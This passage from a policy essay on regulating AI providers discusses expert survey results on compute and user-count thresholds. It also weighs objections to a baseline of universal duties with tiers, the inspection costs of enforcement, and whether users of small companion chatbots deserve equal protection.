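| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Different types of threshold should have different roles and metrics | 1.13 |
| There should be at least two tiers of compute threshold | 0.24 |
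| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts clearly favoured combining types of threshold, but had no firm view on how many tiers to use. The statement about having at least two tiers of compute threshold drew the highest share of "I don't know" answers, at 13.7%.

Private-sector participants were less supportive of using compute to pick out systems for further scrutiny, averaging −0.17 compared with 0.79 for everyone else. They also tended to oppose separate thresholds for open models, while the others tended to support them. Only about a fifth of participants, roughly 25 people, came from the private sector, so these differences are suggestive at best.

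Of another 45 participants in a public consultation, 26 said that compute thresholds should complement other types of threshold, and 14 raised deployment context or the number of users as a basis for thresholds. *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory text, allows thresholds to reflect how many users a model may affect.

The survey is limited evidence for a mixed law. Every question was optional, and only about 113 people answered the final ones. The survey never asked whether thresholds were appropriate, which the paper acknowledges may have implied that they were. It also predates California's and New York's frontier AI laws. So the results support using several measures if a law has thresholds, but they don't show that experts prefer tiers to a uniform rule.

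Companies and their investors disagree about what to measure. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that thresholds based on compute or training costs are unlikely to shield small developers. It also objects that they regulate AI development instead of use. But a revenue threshold on its own would exempt both the companion app and the laboratory.

The Center for Data Innovation would instead update the definition of a frontier model as capabilities and efficiency improve.

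### Objections to a floor with tiers

Duties that bind everyone can accumulate until small firms can't afford them, even though each may look cheap. Five more duties at $30,000 each would raise the companion app's compliance costs from 5% of its revenue to 30%. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) predicts that uniform duties will favour large firms and push startups, academics and civil society out of regulated fields or towards unregulated alternatives. That danger is real, although the paper overstates how uniform the EU's AI Act is, since the Act simplifies some paperwork for smaller companies.

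A legislature could require every new floor duty to pass the break-even test for a small provider, and could cap the total cost. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a related approach, in which smaller companies report some things but don't have to run the same evaluations as larger ones. None of these measures would bind a later legislature that wants to look tough after a scandal, so the objection is still a valid warning about politics, even if the original floor is well designed.

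Tiers also bring back the incentive to stay below a threshold. A floor does little to reduce it, because the expensive duties are still in the tiers. In the example, passing 1 million users could add almost $2 million to a provider's costs. Separate triggers would help by spreading out the increase, such as requiring audits from 1 million users and data access from 5 million. The floor mainly helps by limiting the damage from avoidance. A provider that stops at 990,000 users still has to protect teenagers and report injuries, whereas under a fully scaled law it would have no duties.

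The thresholds are also partly arbitrary. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), which proposes three tiers of duties for systems that infer people's mental states, accepts that its thresholds are "provisional legal design, not validated measurements" and that companies may classify themselves strategically. The same is true of every user threshold suggested here. Arnold and Bernardo reply that a speed limit of 65 miles an hour is no less arbitrary and that governments manage anyway. Their reply is fair as long as someone can change the threshold, and they consider updating perhaps the most important part of an AI law.

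Many systems may need no minimum duties at all. A spelling corrector with 300 users should not have to register, because requiring it would waste everybody's time. Minimum duties should therefore cover only particular kinds of system, such as companion chatbots and general-purpose models, but companies will argue about which systems belong to these kinds, as they already do with video-game characters.

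Arnold and Bernardo also mention exempting a model that has not materially contributed to a given risk after months of deployment. This would work better for large providers, since a clean record at a small one is very weak evidence. A clean record is also no evidence that a model's weights are safe from theft.

The most serious objection is that regulators may lack the staff to oversee everyone. Röttger and colleagues warn that monitoring both reach and capability takes two kinds of expertise and could strain a regulator. Handling reports also costs money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that processing mandatory cyber incident reports will cost the American cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger.

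Officials don't have to inspect every provider every year. If 10,000 small providers register and 20 inspectors each check 50 of them, a provider has a 10% chance of a visit in any year and about a 41% chance over five years. Suppose a dishonest provider saves $30,000 a year by ignoring the floor, and a visit always exposes it. The fine would then have to exceed $300,000 to outweigh the expected savings. That is half the companion app's revenue, and its provider might never pay, so an order to shut down the service is probably a better deterrent.

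If nobody pays for inspectors, the duties that bind everyone will mostly burden honest companies. American drug compounding is a discouraging precedent, since officials had the power to stop the New England Compounding Center and didn't use it. A legislature that won't fund random checks should impose very few universal duties and spend its money on overseeing the few developers and products where failure would be worst.

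### Is it fair to protect users of small services less?

A parent whose child used the companion app could reasonably reject the reasoning so far, which aims to get the most safety for a given cost. The child faced at least as much danger as a child using a large chatbot, and it is no comfort to the parent that few other children were exposed.

This is a good argument for equal protection, which could mean that every service should meet the same standard of safety, for example by responding properly to a suicidal user. It could also mean that every service should prove it meets the standard in the same way, with the same audits and documents. The first is much easier to defend. The United States, for example, exempts small firms from written emergency plans but still holds them to the same safety standard.

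The distinction isn't perfect, because having to prove compliance also helps protect users. If auditors check the large chatbot and nobody checks the small app, the child on the small app is less safe even though the same legal standard applies to both. Fairness therefore supports some checking everywhere, such as random inspections and audits after complaints.

Cost still matters. Few people would say that everyone has a right to every safeguard at any price, and a village clinic does not wrong its patients by lacking a city hospital's equipment. If the full set of duties costs $33 per user on the app and 2 cents on the chatbot, requiring the same of both may force the app to close. Some of its users may value it because the large services don't suit them.

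For adults, disclosure can partly substitute for other safeguards. A person who knows that a service is small and unaudited can decide whether to accept a modest risk of bad advice. That reasoning is much weaker for teenagers, who may not understand the risk, and for harms that users can't foresee. Teenagers have a strong enough claim to the same basic safeguards that a provider unable to afford those safeguards should not serve teenagers.

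An injured user also has the same claim to compensation whatever the company's size, so Hacker and Holweg are right to leave small firms' liability intact. But a company with $600,000 in revenue may be unable to pay much of the compensation for a serious injury, which is another reason to require prevention.

People who never use the system have the strongest claim to protection. If someone steals a laboratory's model and uses it in an attack, the victims had no chance to weigh its risks and may have gained nothing from it. They have no reason to accept weaker security just because the laboratory has no customers.
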